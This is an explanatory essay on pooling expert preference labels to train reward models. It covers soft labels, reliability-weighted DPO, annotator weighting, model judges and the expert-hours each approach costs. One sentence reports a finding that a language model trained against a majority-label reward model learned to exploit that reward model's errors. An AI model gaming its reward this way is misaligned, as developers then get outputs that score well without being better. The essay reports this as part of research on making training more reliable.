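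Organisers can learn something about an expert's reliability, without known answers or other experts, by showing them the same comparison twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies in existing ratings of AI replies. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When people rated the harmfulness of two requests that meant the same thing in different words, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Personal characteristics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so organisers have to measure each expert's consistency.

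For preference labels, an expert's repeat rate (the share of repeated comparisons on which they give the same label) limits how accurate they can be. The earlier formula for two equally accurate judges also applies to one person judging twice, as long as they don't remember their first answer. By that formula, an expert with a repeat rate of 82% can be right on at most 90% of comparisons. A repeat rate estimated from only 20 repeats is rough, with a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Organisers should leave time between the two showings, because an expert who remembers the first answer will look more consistent than they are.

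Swapping the order of the outputs makes the test more informative. An expert who always picks the first output will seem perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will reverse their choice every time it is swapped. Rewording can expose other habits. For example, an organiser could lengthen one output without adding content and see whether the expert's preference changes.

These tests detect noise, but they detect bias only when the organisers change the feature that causes it. The expert with the 82% repeat rate could be right on only 50% of comparisons if half of their settled opinions are wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass a consistency test without answering the question the developer asked. A researcher who wrongly believes that a technique cannot generalise will keep marking down proposals that use it, whatever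 their order or wording.

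## Training a reward model on pooled expert judgments

Organisers can express the pooled judgment on each pair of outputs as q, the probability that output A is better, whichever pooling method they use. A developer can train the reward model on q itself, as a soft label, or first round q to a plain choice between A and B. Rounding loses the difference between a 60% judgment and a 99% one.

### The loss for a soft label

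If Δ is the score difference r_A − r_B, and σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins (the logistic function of Δ), the loss for a soft label is

−[q · log σ(Δ) + (1 − q) · log(1 − σ(Δ))]

Training changes Δ in proportion to q − σ(Δ), so Δ stops changing when the predicted probability σ(Δ) equals q, which happens at Δ = ln(q / (1 − q)). For q = 0.8, the best-fitting difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. A hard label sets q = 1. Since σ(Δ) is always below 1, training on a hard label keeps increasing Δ without limit.

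| Score difference Δ | 0 | 1.39 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with a hard label for A | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Loss with a soft label of 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.01 |

A developer can get the same effect as a soft label by keeping every expert's vote as a separate hard label. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove that votes drawn at random from a panel have the same expected loss and gradient as the panel's soft label. Three votes for A and two for B therefore have the same effect, on average, as a soft label of q = 0.6. The disagreement is lost only when the developer replaces the votes with the majority's choice. In a test on 10,000 small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, the calibration error was about 0.019 for both soft labels and randomly drawn votes, but 0.070 for majority labels.

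Soft labels from small panels are noisy. If 80% of all experts would choose A, a panel of five will choose it unanimously about a third of the time, which gives A a label of 100%, the same as a hard label. A simple correction is to add one imaginary vote for each output, which turns five votes out of five into six out of seven, or 86%.

For text, the evidence on soft labels is mixed. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with soft labels and with majority labels on MultiPref, a public set of comparisons with several annotators per pair. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the soft-label model picked the right answer 71.7% of the time and the majority-label model 75.9%. On a second test the soft-label model did better, with 59.3% against 57.1% and a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.236 against 0.295.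 The researchers also trained a language model against each reward model, and report that its answers quickly got worse with majority labels, as it learned to exploit the reward model's errors, but not with soft labels.

### Two ways to reach 60%

A label of q = 0.6 can mean that three confident experts chose A and two equally confident experts chose B. It can also mean that all five lean towards A but are each only 60% sure. Different pooling rules treat these panels differently:

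| Pooling rule | Three 95% sure of A, two 95% sure of B | Five 60% sure of A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | A |
| Share of votes for A | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Average probability | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Multiplied odds, if each expert has separate evidence | 0.95 | 0.88 |

If the first panel disagrees about how much novelty is worth, 0.6 describes the field fairly well, and multiplying the odds would hide a real difference in values. For the second panel, 0.88 is closer to the truth if each expert has noticed a different weakness in B, because their evidence adds up, but 0.6 is right if all five read the same inconclusive paper.

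Once the organisers have settled on 0.6, an ordinary reward model learns the same score difference from both panels, about 0.41. This is harmless if the developer only wants to know which output would win more votes. But it matters when the developer trains a language model to seek high scores, because a proposal that divides experts can get the same middling score as one they all find average.

Fang and colleagues separate these cases by having the reward model predict a spread s for each output as well as a mean score r:

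P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A difference of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 gives 60%, and so does a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale.

Fang and colleagues therefore also ask judges whether each output, considered by itself, clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of judges say an output clears the low bar and 50% say it clears the high one, its mean and spread are both 1. If only 60% say it clears the low bar and 50% still say it clears the high one, the mean is still 1 but the spread is about 4.

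With these extra labels, the models trained on MultiPref scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, up from 73.2%. The answers about the bars came from other AI models, so some of the gain may come from those models' knowledge. A panel of experts could answer the same two questions, but nobody has tested whether this would help as much.

### Dropping, scaling and reversing

Developers can also use reliability to decide how much each label should count. They can drop doubtful pairs, multiply the loss on each pair by its reliability, or model the chance that the label is the wrong way round. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability p, and the label has a reliability w, the third approach uses the loss

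−log[w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)]

The approaches differ most when the model disagrees with the label. The table shows how strongly an 80% reliable label for A pushes Δ up.

| Treatment of the label | Model favours B (Δ = −3) | Undecided (Δ = 0) | Model favours A (Δ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Loss scaled by 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Soft label of 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
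| 20% chance of reversal | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Only the soft label lowers the reward model's confidence in A when it is too high. Scaling makes that confidence grow more slowly but sets no limit on it. The reversal model gives little weight to a label that the reward model confidently contradicts, because a mistaken label is then the likelier explanation. This helps with slips, such as clicking the wrong button. But if a specialist has noticed a flaw that the reward model cannot yet detect, the reversal model discounts the most informative label in the set.

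In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) apply the reversal formula to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and learn a separate w for every pair. In DPO, an output's score depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. The method is ordinary DPO when w = 1, ignores the label when w = ½, and reverses the label when w = 0.

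One free weight per label could explain away any data, so Luo and colleagues add a penalty for distrust. With u = −log w, the penalty is

λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The researchers choose the settings λ and a. The penalty is zero for a fully trusted label and levels off, so it stays limited even for a complete reversal. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the language model. A label keeps a weight of exactly 1 if the model agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. With the settings from their language-model experiment, a label that the model contradicts by 1.5 standard deviations gets a first weight of 0.74, and one it contradicts by 3 gets 0.60. No weight falls below ½ with these settings, so the experiment weakened suspicious labels but never reversed any.

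Luo and colleagues also prove that a single label can reveal little. Pairs with close scores therefore need second and third opinions. Suppose the true score difference is 1.39 and the label is as likely to be reversed as not. Even someone who knew the true difference would be wrong 20% of the time about whether the label was reversed. Finding every reversed label among 10,000 pairs would require score differences of around ln 10,000, or 9, and almost nobody would dispute pairs that far apart.

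In simulations that reversed labels only on clear-cut pairs, the method flagged 95% of the reversed labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. The researchers then trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. The table shows how often a reward model scored this model's answers higher than those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels (50% means equally good).

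| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DPO with the same soft label for every pair | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO, an earlier method | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Giving every pair the same soft label worsened the results, even though the researchers used the true error rate to set that label. The soft labels in this test gave no information about which pairs were doubtful, whereas an expert panel's would.

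Reliability-weighted DPO performed well despite the reversed labels, but probably not mainly because it detected them. It flagged only 30–31% of them, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, which mixes each label with its opposite by a fixed rule, did just as well, even though its corrections targeted reversed labels no better than chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed. Part of the benefit seems to come from training less strongly on some labels, whether or not they are wrong. The test also reversed labels at random, whereas experts' mistakes are not random.

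### Weighting pairs by agreement between reliable annotators

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the annotators' identities. They first run a Dawid–Skene model with three possible answers (A, B or a tie) and drop the pairs whose estimated label is a tie. For the rest, they leave out the annotators who voted for a tie, add up the estimated reliability of the others and calculate the share P that supports A. The consistency of the pair is

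s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

and they multiply the pair's DPO loss by

½ (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

where λ sets how sharply the weights differ. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a four-to-one split 0.64 and a three-to-two split 0.51. A unanimous pair therefore counts only 1.7 times as much as the most divided one.

The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and on 11,824 comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset. They used two language models and three training methods, and compared the results with training on equally weighted votes. A model judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational answers, the method had a higher win rate than equally weighted votes in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and training method, by 0.1 to 11.7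 points after adjustment for answer length. The table breaks down the effect for one model, Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on MultiPref. Arena-Hard is a test with more difficult requests.

| Labels used for training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Consistency weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Equal votes, least confident pairs removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
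| Estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated labels and consistency weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Consistency weights did not help without the estimated labels, which produced most of the gain. But the estimation step also produced far more ties, removing 29% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, compared with 12% of each under equal voting. Huang and colleagues did not train on equal-vote labels after removing the same number of disputed pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing which annotators to trust and how much from discarding close calls.

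HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so the researchers treated all the first-listed labels as coming from one annotator, all the second-listed labels as coming from another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but a position doesn't correspond to one person with a stable level of skill. The method still helped, which suggests that much of its benefit doesn't depend on identifying reliable people.

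### What happens when only undisputed pairs remain

Dropping pairs does little harm when labels are almost free. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to label data for a larger one. Keeping only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence raised average accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0%, compared with 65.7% for training on human labels.

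A panel of experts produces far fewer labels. Suppose five experts judge 1,000 pairs, and each is right 70% of the time and errs independently. They agree unanimously on about 170 pairs, and 99% of those labels are correct. The majority vote labels all 1,000 pairs but is right on only 84% of them. As a rough rule, n labels are as useful as n(2a − 1)² perfect labels, where a is the share that are correct. The unanimous labels are then worth about 160 perfect labels, and the full set of majority labels about 450.

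This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, but the undisputed pairs are mostly the easy ones. There may also be very few of them (only 19 of about 540 comparisons passed both of TASTE's filters). A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to tell good proposals from poor ones without learning to distinguish among good ones, which becomes a problem once the language model improves and all its outputs are good. A unanimity rule would also remove a larger share of arts pairs than of law pairs, because annotators of research reports agreed less about the arts.

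Filtering can distort the data in other ways too. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that keep only the training pairs that seem most useful. When two of these methods kept few pairs, the preferred answer was increasingly the longer one, and the reward model's errors rose sharply. *Toward a generalizable machine learning workflow for neurodegenerative disease staging* used several models, each trained on one person's annotations, to label images of brain tissue. A new model trained on these labels did best when at least two of the models had to agree on each label, and got worse as the required number rose, although the paper elsewhere names four as the best setting.

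### Learning from scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues trained reward models on their scientists' ratings of AI-generated ideas. They turned the ratings into preferences between pairs of ideas and trained the model to score two ideas further apart when their ratings differed more. They used only four pairs from each ranking of five ideas, because adding the pairs implied by those four made the model memorise its training data. With the added pairs, accuracy reached about 90% in training but stayed below 60% on new pairs. A developer who turns a Delphi ranking of eight items into 28 pairwise labels could run into the same problem.

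| Field of the reward model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Medicine | 67% | 60% | 66% |
| Chemistry | 60% | 48% | 62% |

These figures show how often the model predicted a scientist's preference on held-out pairs. Chemistry supplied only 3% of the papers, and a single model trained on all four fields did better there, reaching 59% on feasibility. The best existing reward models were close to chance. However, a language model that searched the literature and compared the two ideas directly, without training on the ratings, matched the scientists' preferences 59–61% of the time. Training on expert ratings therefore gives a modest advantage of at most about eight points.

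The tests show that a model can learn something about scientists' taste that carries over to new ideas. They do not show that the preferred ideas are better, since nobody carried out any of the ideas. They also provide no evidence about pooling, because only one scientist rated each idea. Bao and colleagues point out that their models exceed the 61% agreement between peer reviewers, but that figure comes from a different task.

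Driss and colleagues use expert labels to decide how much other labels should count. They start with a large mixed dataset, such as 155,577 votes by users of Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and a small set of trusted preferences. They train a reward model on the large set and calculate how a slightly higher weight on each training pair would have changed the loss on the trusted set. They then adjust the weights and repeat the process.

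For mathematics, science and coding, with labels from qualified annotators or automatic checks, this lowered the loss on held-out pairs from 0.6631 to 0.5572. Guessing would give 0.693. The probability that the reward model typically assigned to the preferred answer rose from 52% to 57%. In a related test, reweighting the whole dataset also beat the best method of selecting pairs, with a loss of 0.578 against 0.619.

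The trusted set can be small. With a fixed number of trusted pairs, Driss and colleagues got the best results by using 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data. Adding 110,000 AI-generated labels to 45,000 human ones did not improve results without learned weights, but with them the combination did best.

A few hundred carefully pooled expert labels could serve as the trusted set. Any bias the experts share would spread to the whole training set, because the method gives more weight to whatever helps predict their choices. Driss and colleagues measured how well the reward models predicted preferences but did not use those models to train a language model, so it's unclear how much its answers would improve.

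### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a reward model trained on equally weighted expert preferences with one trained on the same preferences weighted by each expert's performance on seed questions. Nor does any study appear to have compared models trained on preferences collected before and after a structured discussion. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they estimated reliability from agreement rather than seed questions, used mostly ordinary annotators, and changed which pairs stayed in the training set.

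In a related medical study, *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive-care consultants rated how ill the same 60 patients were, and the researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. They tested the models on whether other patients had left intensive care alive or died there. Majority votes consistently produced inferior models. In most cases, pooling only the consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well worked best. Selecting consultants this way is a crude form of unequal weighting, and the study tested it against real outcomes. However, 60 patients is a small sample, and a model can reproduce a consultant's ratings well even if those ratings are wrong.

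Pooling itself has clearer support. In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, a model trained on the consensus of several experts usually beat models trained on one expert's labels, even at predicting that expert's own labels. This result does not show whether the experts should have been weighted equally.

*A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* compares labels from a consensus between pathologists with labels that used a third pathologist's vote to settle disputes. Models trained on the two sets scored 0.790 and 0.791 on a measure of detection accuracy where 1 is perfect. But the sets differed by only 30 dividing cells, or 0.22% of the total, so the models could hardly have differed.

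Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, found that discussion had a larger effect on the labels themselves. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease, first alone and then together. Their majority vote before discussion missed 11.9% of the cases they judged moderate or worse after discussion. The researchers trained on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades. They used 3,737 images with discussed grades to choose settings such as image resolution, but not for training.

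Labels that experts settled by discussion also made improvements easier to see. When Krause and colleagues tested detection of mild or worse disease against majority votes, higher image resolution seemed to raise the score by less than 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Against the discussed labels, the same change raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984. A developer with a few hundred pooled expert preferences might likewise gain more by using them to choose between reward models than by adding them to the training data.

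Performance weighting probably has too small an effect on a trained reward model to measure easily. In the earlier panel where one expert was right 85% of the time and two were right 65%, ideal weights raised label accuracy from 81% to 85%. By the rough rule above, that is equivalent to having about 27% more labels. If this makes the reward model two percentage points more accurate, and the versions trained with and without weighting disagree on 10% of test pairs, detecting the difference reliably would take about 2,000 test pairs with known answers. TASTE has 92 pairs, none with known answers, and the collection of research ideas with published results has 1,585.

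## What expert judgments cost and how to spend the hours

GDPval's graders needed over an hour for an average comparison. At that pace, one person would need about a year of full-time work to judge 2,000 test pairs. The graders had to read a request, with up to 17 reference files, and then compare pieces of work that take a professional about seven hours to produce. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt all 220 tasks three times and gave each attempt to three graders. That is 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours, to test a single model. The total may be lower, because graders sometimes ranked several pieces of work together.

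### Hours and money per label

TASTE's researchers worked much faster. Each spent 90 minutes rating the 15 proposals for five questions and another 60 minutes discussing them in pairs. Four researchers worked on each of the 45 questions, for a total of 90 expert-hours, 54 for rating and 36 for discussion. This work produced 92 pairs, so each pair took about one expert-hour, much as in GDPval.

But the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and some appear in as many as ten pairs. If each proposal could appear only once, there would be at most 25 pairs, at 3.6 hours each. A researcher who misreads a proposal that appears in ten pairs can get several labels wrong.

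The 92 pairs took little expert time because the researchers gave scores. Someone who scores 15 proposals in 90 minutes has implicitly compared 105 pairs, minus any ties. But those comparisons rest on only 15 judgments, and when Bao and colleagues added pairs that could be inferred from others, their reward models memorised the training data. A developer should therefore budget by the number of outputs an expert reads rather than the number of pairs.

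The speed of the work may also have made TASTE less accurate. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong calculated that rating and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

Prices are harder to establish than hours. Baig and colleagues paid "professional rates", and Patwardhan and colleagues describe their experts as "well compensated". Patwardhan and colleagues priced the tasks themselves by multiplying the completion time by the median US wage for the occupation. A developer could price grading the same way, but the estimate would probably be too low because GDPval's experts averaged 14 years of experience. At an assumed $100 an hour, TASTE's 90 hours would cost $9,000 and one GDPval model test would cost about $200,000.

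### The organisers' time

Seed questions and formal panels also take up the organisers' time. Cooke and Goossens report that most of the Classical Model studies they reviewed took one to three person-months, or 160 to 480 hours at 160 hours a month. They expect that leaving out the seed questions would reduce this time only somewhat.

Hanea and Nane call the classical model "fairly demanding". *How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson, 2016) divides the work into 13 steps, seven of them before the main session. Organisers have to define the problem, choose the real questions and the seed questions, recruit experts, write and pilot the questionnaire, and train everyone. After the session, they combine the answers, check how much the result depends on particular experts or seed questions, give the experts feedback and write everything up.

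Total expert-hours grow with the size of the panel. For a US study of how 33 pathogens spread, 48 experts attended a two-day workshop in May 2017, according to Research Outreach, a science communication outlet. If they all worked eight-hour days, the workshop took 768 expert-hours.

Risk analysts can spread these costs over many answers. The studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed contain more than 67,000 probability distributions from over 500 experts, an average of well over a hundred each. An expert who needs an hour for each comparison would take weeks to give that many preference labels. Cooke and Goossens advise limiting a session to half a day and warn that fatigue sets in after two hours. Three experts splitting 300 hours of comparisons evenly would each need 50 two-hour sessions, and ten experts would each need 15.

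### What another expert adds

Asking more experts about the same pair helps less and less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert scores an output with a random error of variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n scores then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent experts would have an error variance of σ² divided by their number, so the panel is worth

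n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. This is the same formula that gave the value of related seed questions.

| Experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is worth no more than two independent experts. Going from three experts to five takes 67% more hours and raises the panel's value by only 11%. Three experts whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth slightly more than ten whose errors correlate at 0.5. Recruiting from different laboratories or schools of thought could therefore help more than enlarging the panel, if it makes the experts' errors less alike.

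The formula applies to averages of scores, but the accuracy of majority votes also has a ceiling. In the earlier example of shared mistakes, all the judges get the same 20 of every 100 pairs wrong, and each judge is right on 76% of the rest. One judge is right on 61% of all pairs, a majority vote of three on 68% and a majority vote of five on 73%. Adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 80%.

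### More pairs or more opinions

A developer with a fixed number of hours has to choose between labelling many pairs of answers once and labelling fewer pairs several times. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by training one set of model judges on 50,000 pairs labelled once and another on 5,000 pairs labelled ten times. The judges had to state the probability that a typical rater would prefer one answer to the other.

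The judges trained on more comparisons usually did better. Starting from Google's Gemma-2-9B, they matched the majority label on 87% of test comparisons, against 83% for those trained on repeated labels. Starting from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 86% and 83%. On 1,000 comparisons labelled by people, the advantage was 3 to 5 percentage points, but it shrank to about 1 point when the repeated-label judges also learned to write out their reasoning.

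These results don't isolate the benefit of covering more comparisons, because the two sets of judges also learned differently. The repeated-label judges learned by imitation, while the single-label judges learned by reinforcement, with a reward based on the Brier score. When Li and colleagues based the reward on the log score instead, the single-label judges' advantage shrank on Gemma, and on Qwen they did slightly worse than the repeated-label judges.

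The training labels also came from a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as a randomly chosen persona each time. The target was Gemini's average answer. The study therefore shows how to learn that average efficiently, but not whether ten specialists would correct a mistake that one specialist makes.

The rough rule from the previous section also favours labelling more pairs over repeating judgments. Under this rule, n labels are worth n(2a − 1)² perfect ones, where a is the share that are correct. If experts are right 75% of the time and one expert judges each of 300 pairs, the labels are worth 75 perfect ones. If three experts who err independently judge each of 100 pairs, the majority is right on 84%, and the 100 majority labels are worth only 47 perfect ones. Single labels are worth more at every level of accuracy between guessing and perfection, and repetition is even less worthwhile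 when experts make the same mistakes.

Organisers can save expert time by asking for a third opinion only when the first two experts disagree. The majority label is the same as if all three had judged every pair, but at 75% accuracy each pair takes an average of 2.4 judgments instead of three. The same 300 hours then cover 126 pairs, equivalent to 60 perfect labels.

By the same rule, doubling the time experts spend on each pair, which halves the number of labels, is worthwhile only if (2a − 1)² at least doubles. An expert who is right 82% of the time, as GDPval's agreement rate implies, would have to reach 95%. One who is right 62% of the time, as the agreement before discussion in TASTE implies, would have to reach only 67%. Extra time is therefore more likely to be worthwhile on hard comparisons, where experts are close to guessing.

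All of this concerns training, where errors on different pairs can partly cancel out. When someone uses a single label to decide which of two experiments to fund, no other labels offset its error, so it is easier to justify getting several experts' opinions on that pair.

### Model judges

Once built, model judges take almost no expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one to compare GDPval work the way their professionals did. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If errors are independent and the experts are right on 82% of comparisons, the model judge is right on about 75%. By the rough rule, 17 of its labels are worth about as much as 10 expert labels, which would take an expert over ten hours.

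However, the rule assumes that errors are random. If the model judge consistently scores a certain layout higher, a thousand more labels will only strengthen that bias in the reward model. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider their grader a full substitute for experts, and it cannot grade every task.

Model judges do much worse on research proposals. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues reported that the best of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Fable 5 was only narrowly above the range that chance would produce, and the other 18 models were within it. By the same calculation as for GDPval, it would take about seven of Fable 5's labels to equal one from a researcher. The true number could be very different, because a result on 92 overlapping pairs is imprecise.

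Some of the gap may come from how the models were used. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. The LessWrong commenter who questioned the researchers' ten minutes also thought the models had too few resources, since Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web.

Baig and colleagues found two biases in the models' judgments that a developer can partly correct. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can reduce this effect by asking about both orders and averaging the answers. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

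Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. When Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations, they often found crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A developer who wants to replace experts with a model judge would need to test it on new researchers as well as new proposals.

### Sending experts only the disputed pairs

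A developer can also have several models label every pair and ask experts only about the pairs the models disagree on. Suppose two models label 1,000 pairs, and each is independently right on 75% of them. They agree on 625 pairs and are right on 90% of these. Experts who are right 82% of the time then label the other 375. If each expert label takes an hour, this method takes 375 expert hours and the combined labels are 87% accurate. Getting a single expert label for every pair would take 1,000 hours, and the labels would be 82% accurate.

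The method fails when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 pairs have a feature that misleads both models, such as a confident but empty literature review, and each model is independently right on 88% of the other 850. Each model's overall accuracy is still 75%, but now they agree on about 820 pairs and are wrong on 162 of these. The experts see only the remaining 180 pairs, which include none of the 150 misleading ones, and the final labels are 81% accurate.

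A developer who looked only at hours would think the second case was more successful, because the experts had half as much work. Using models from different companies should prevent more shared mistakes than giving one model several personas. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, the personas behaved much like a single judge.

Experts can check a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree, but a small sample can't reliably distinguish the first case, in which an expert would agree with the models on about 76% of these pairs, from the second, in which the figure would be about 69%. That would take around 400 checks, which would need more hours than the method leaves for the disputed pairs. Testing for suspected mistakes directly would take less time, for instance by adding an empty literature review to a weak proposal and seeing whether both models' judgments change.

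### Three ways to spend 300 hours

Suppose a developer can pay for 300 expert-hours, a comparison takes an hour, and each of three experts is right 75% of the time with independent errors. The experts could label 300 pairs once each. Or each could first answer 30 seed comparisons, about enough to detect someone who is guessing, and then all three could judge the same 70 new pairs. Or two experts could judge each pair and then discuss it. If each expert spends 40 minutes in discussion per hour of rating, as in TASTE, each pair takes 3⅓ expert-hours.

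| | Single labels | Triple labels with seeds | Paired discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on seeds | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Hours on discussion | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Hours judging new pairs | 300 | 210 | 180 |
| New pairs labelled | 300 | 70 | 90 |
| Accuracy of the final label | 75% | 84% | Unknown |
| Value in perfect labels | 75 | 33 | 23 if accuracy stays at 75%, 44 if it reaches 85% |
| Cost per pair at $100 an hour | $100 | $429 | $333 |

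Single labels are the best choice for training a reward model if the experts are similarly competent and new pairs are easy to produce. The developer can also send each pair to the expert who knows its subject best, which fits Baig and colleagues' advice to organise future data collection around researchers' narrower specialties. The main drawback is that the developer doesn't learn how much the experts disagree. Having a second expert judge 30 of the pairs would give a rough agreement rate, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and still leave 270 labelled pairs.

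Triple labels with seeds give the developer a small set of more accurate labels and some evidence about each expert. All three experts would agree on about 31 of the 70 pairs, and 96% of those labels would be correct. This plan makes most sense when each label has to be reliable individually, as in an answer key used to examine a model's individual mistakes. Shared errors reduce the benefit. If all three experts mislabeled the same 15% of pairs and each expert's overall accuracy stayed at 75%, the majority would be right on 82% of pairs instead of 84%.

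Seeds are also useful without triple labels if one of the three experts may be guessing. 300 single labels are worth 75 perfect labels if nobody is guessing, but only 33 if one expert is. Seeds would take 90 hours and leave 210 for single labels. If the seeds always exposed a guesser, so that the other two experts could do the remaining labeling, those 210 hours would produce labels worth about 53 perfect ones. They would produce the same value if nobody were guessing. The seeds are therefore worth including only if the chance that one of the three is guessing exceeds about 54%.

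A developer who has recruited carefully would rarely think a guesser that likely. But if each seed took ten minutes instead of an hour, all 90 would take 15 hours, and a 9% chance of a guesser would be enough to justify them. Short seeds with planted errors could be that quick, but they would be useful only if they reveal who is guessing on the real comparisons. With ten experts, 30 hour-long seeds each would use up the entire budget.

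Paired discussion is best when experts disagree mainly because one of them has misread something or doesn't know of earlier work. It also gives the developer the experts' reasons, which may show that the instructions are unclear or that the experts value different things. Discussion would have to raise accuracy from 75% to 80% to match the triple labels in the table. Matching 300 single labels would require 96% accuracy, which is hardly plausible.

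Discussion needs a smaller gain in accuracy to match single labels on hard pairs. If experts working alone are right only 62% of the time, 300 single labels are worth 17 perfect ones, and discussion would have to raise accuracy to 72% to match that. TASTE gives no evidence of a gain that large, since agreement across all judgments did not rise after the researchers talked.

Having experts reread each pair alone would take less time than having them meet. If rereading took 15 minutes, 300 hours would cover 240 pairs, and accuracy would have to rise only from 75% to 78% to match single labels. Emery Cooper's corrections to her own ratings suggest that rereading is worth trying before meetings.
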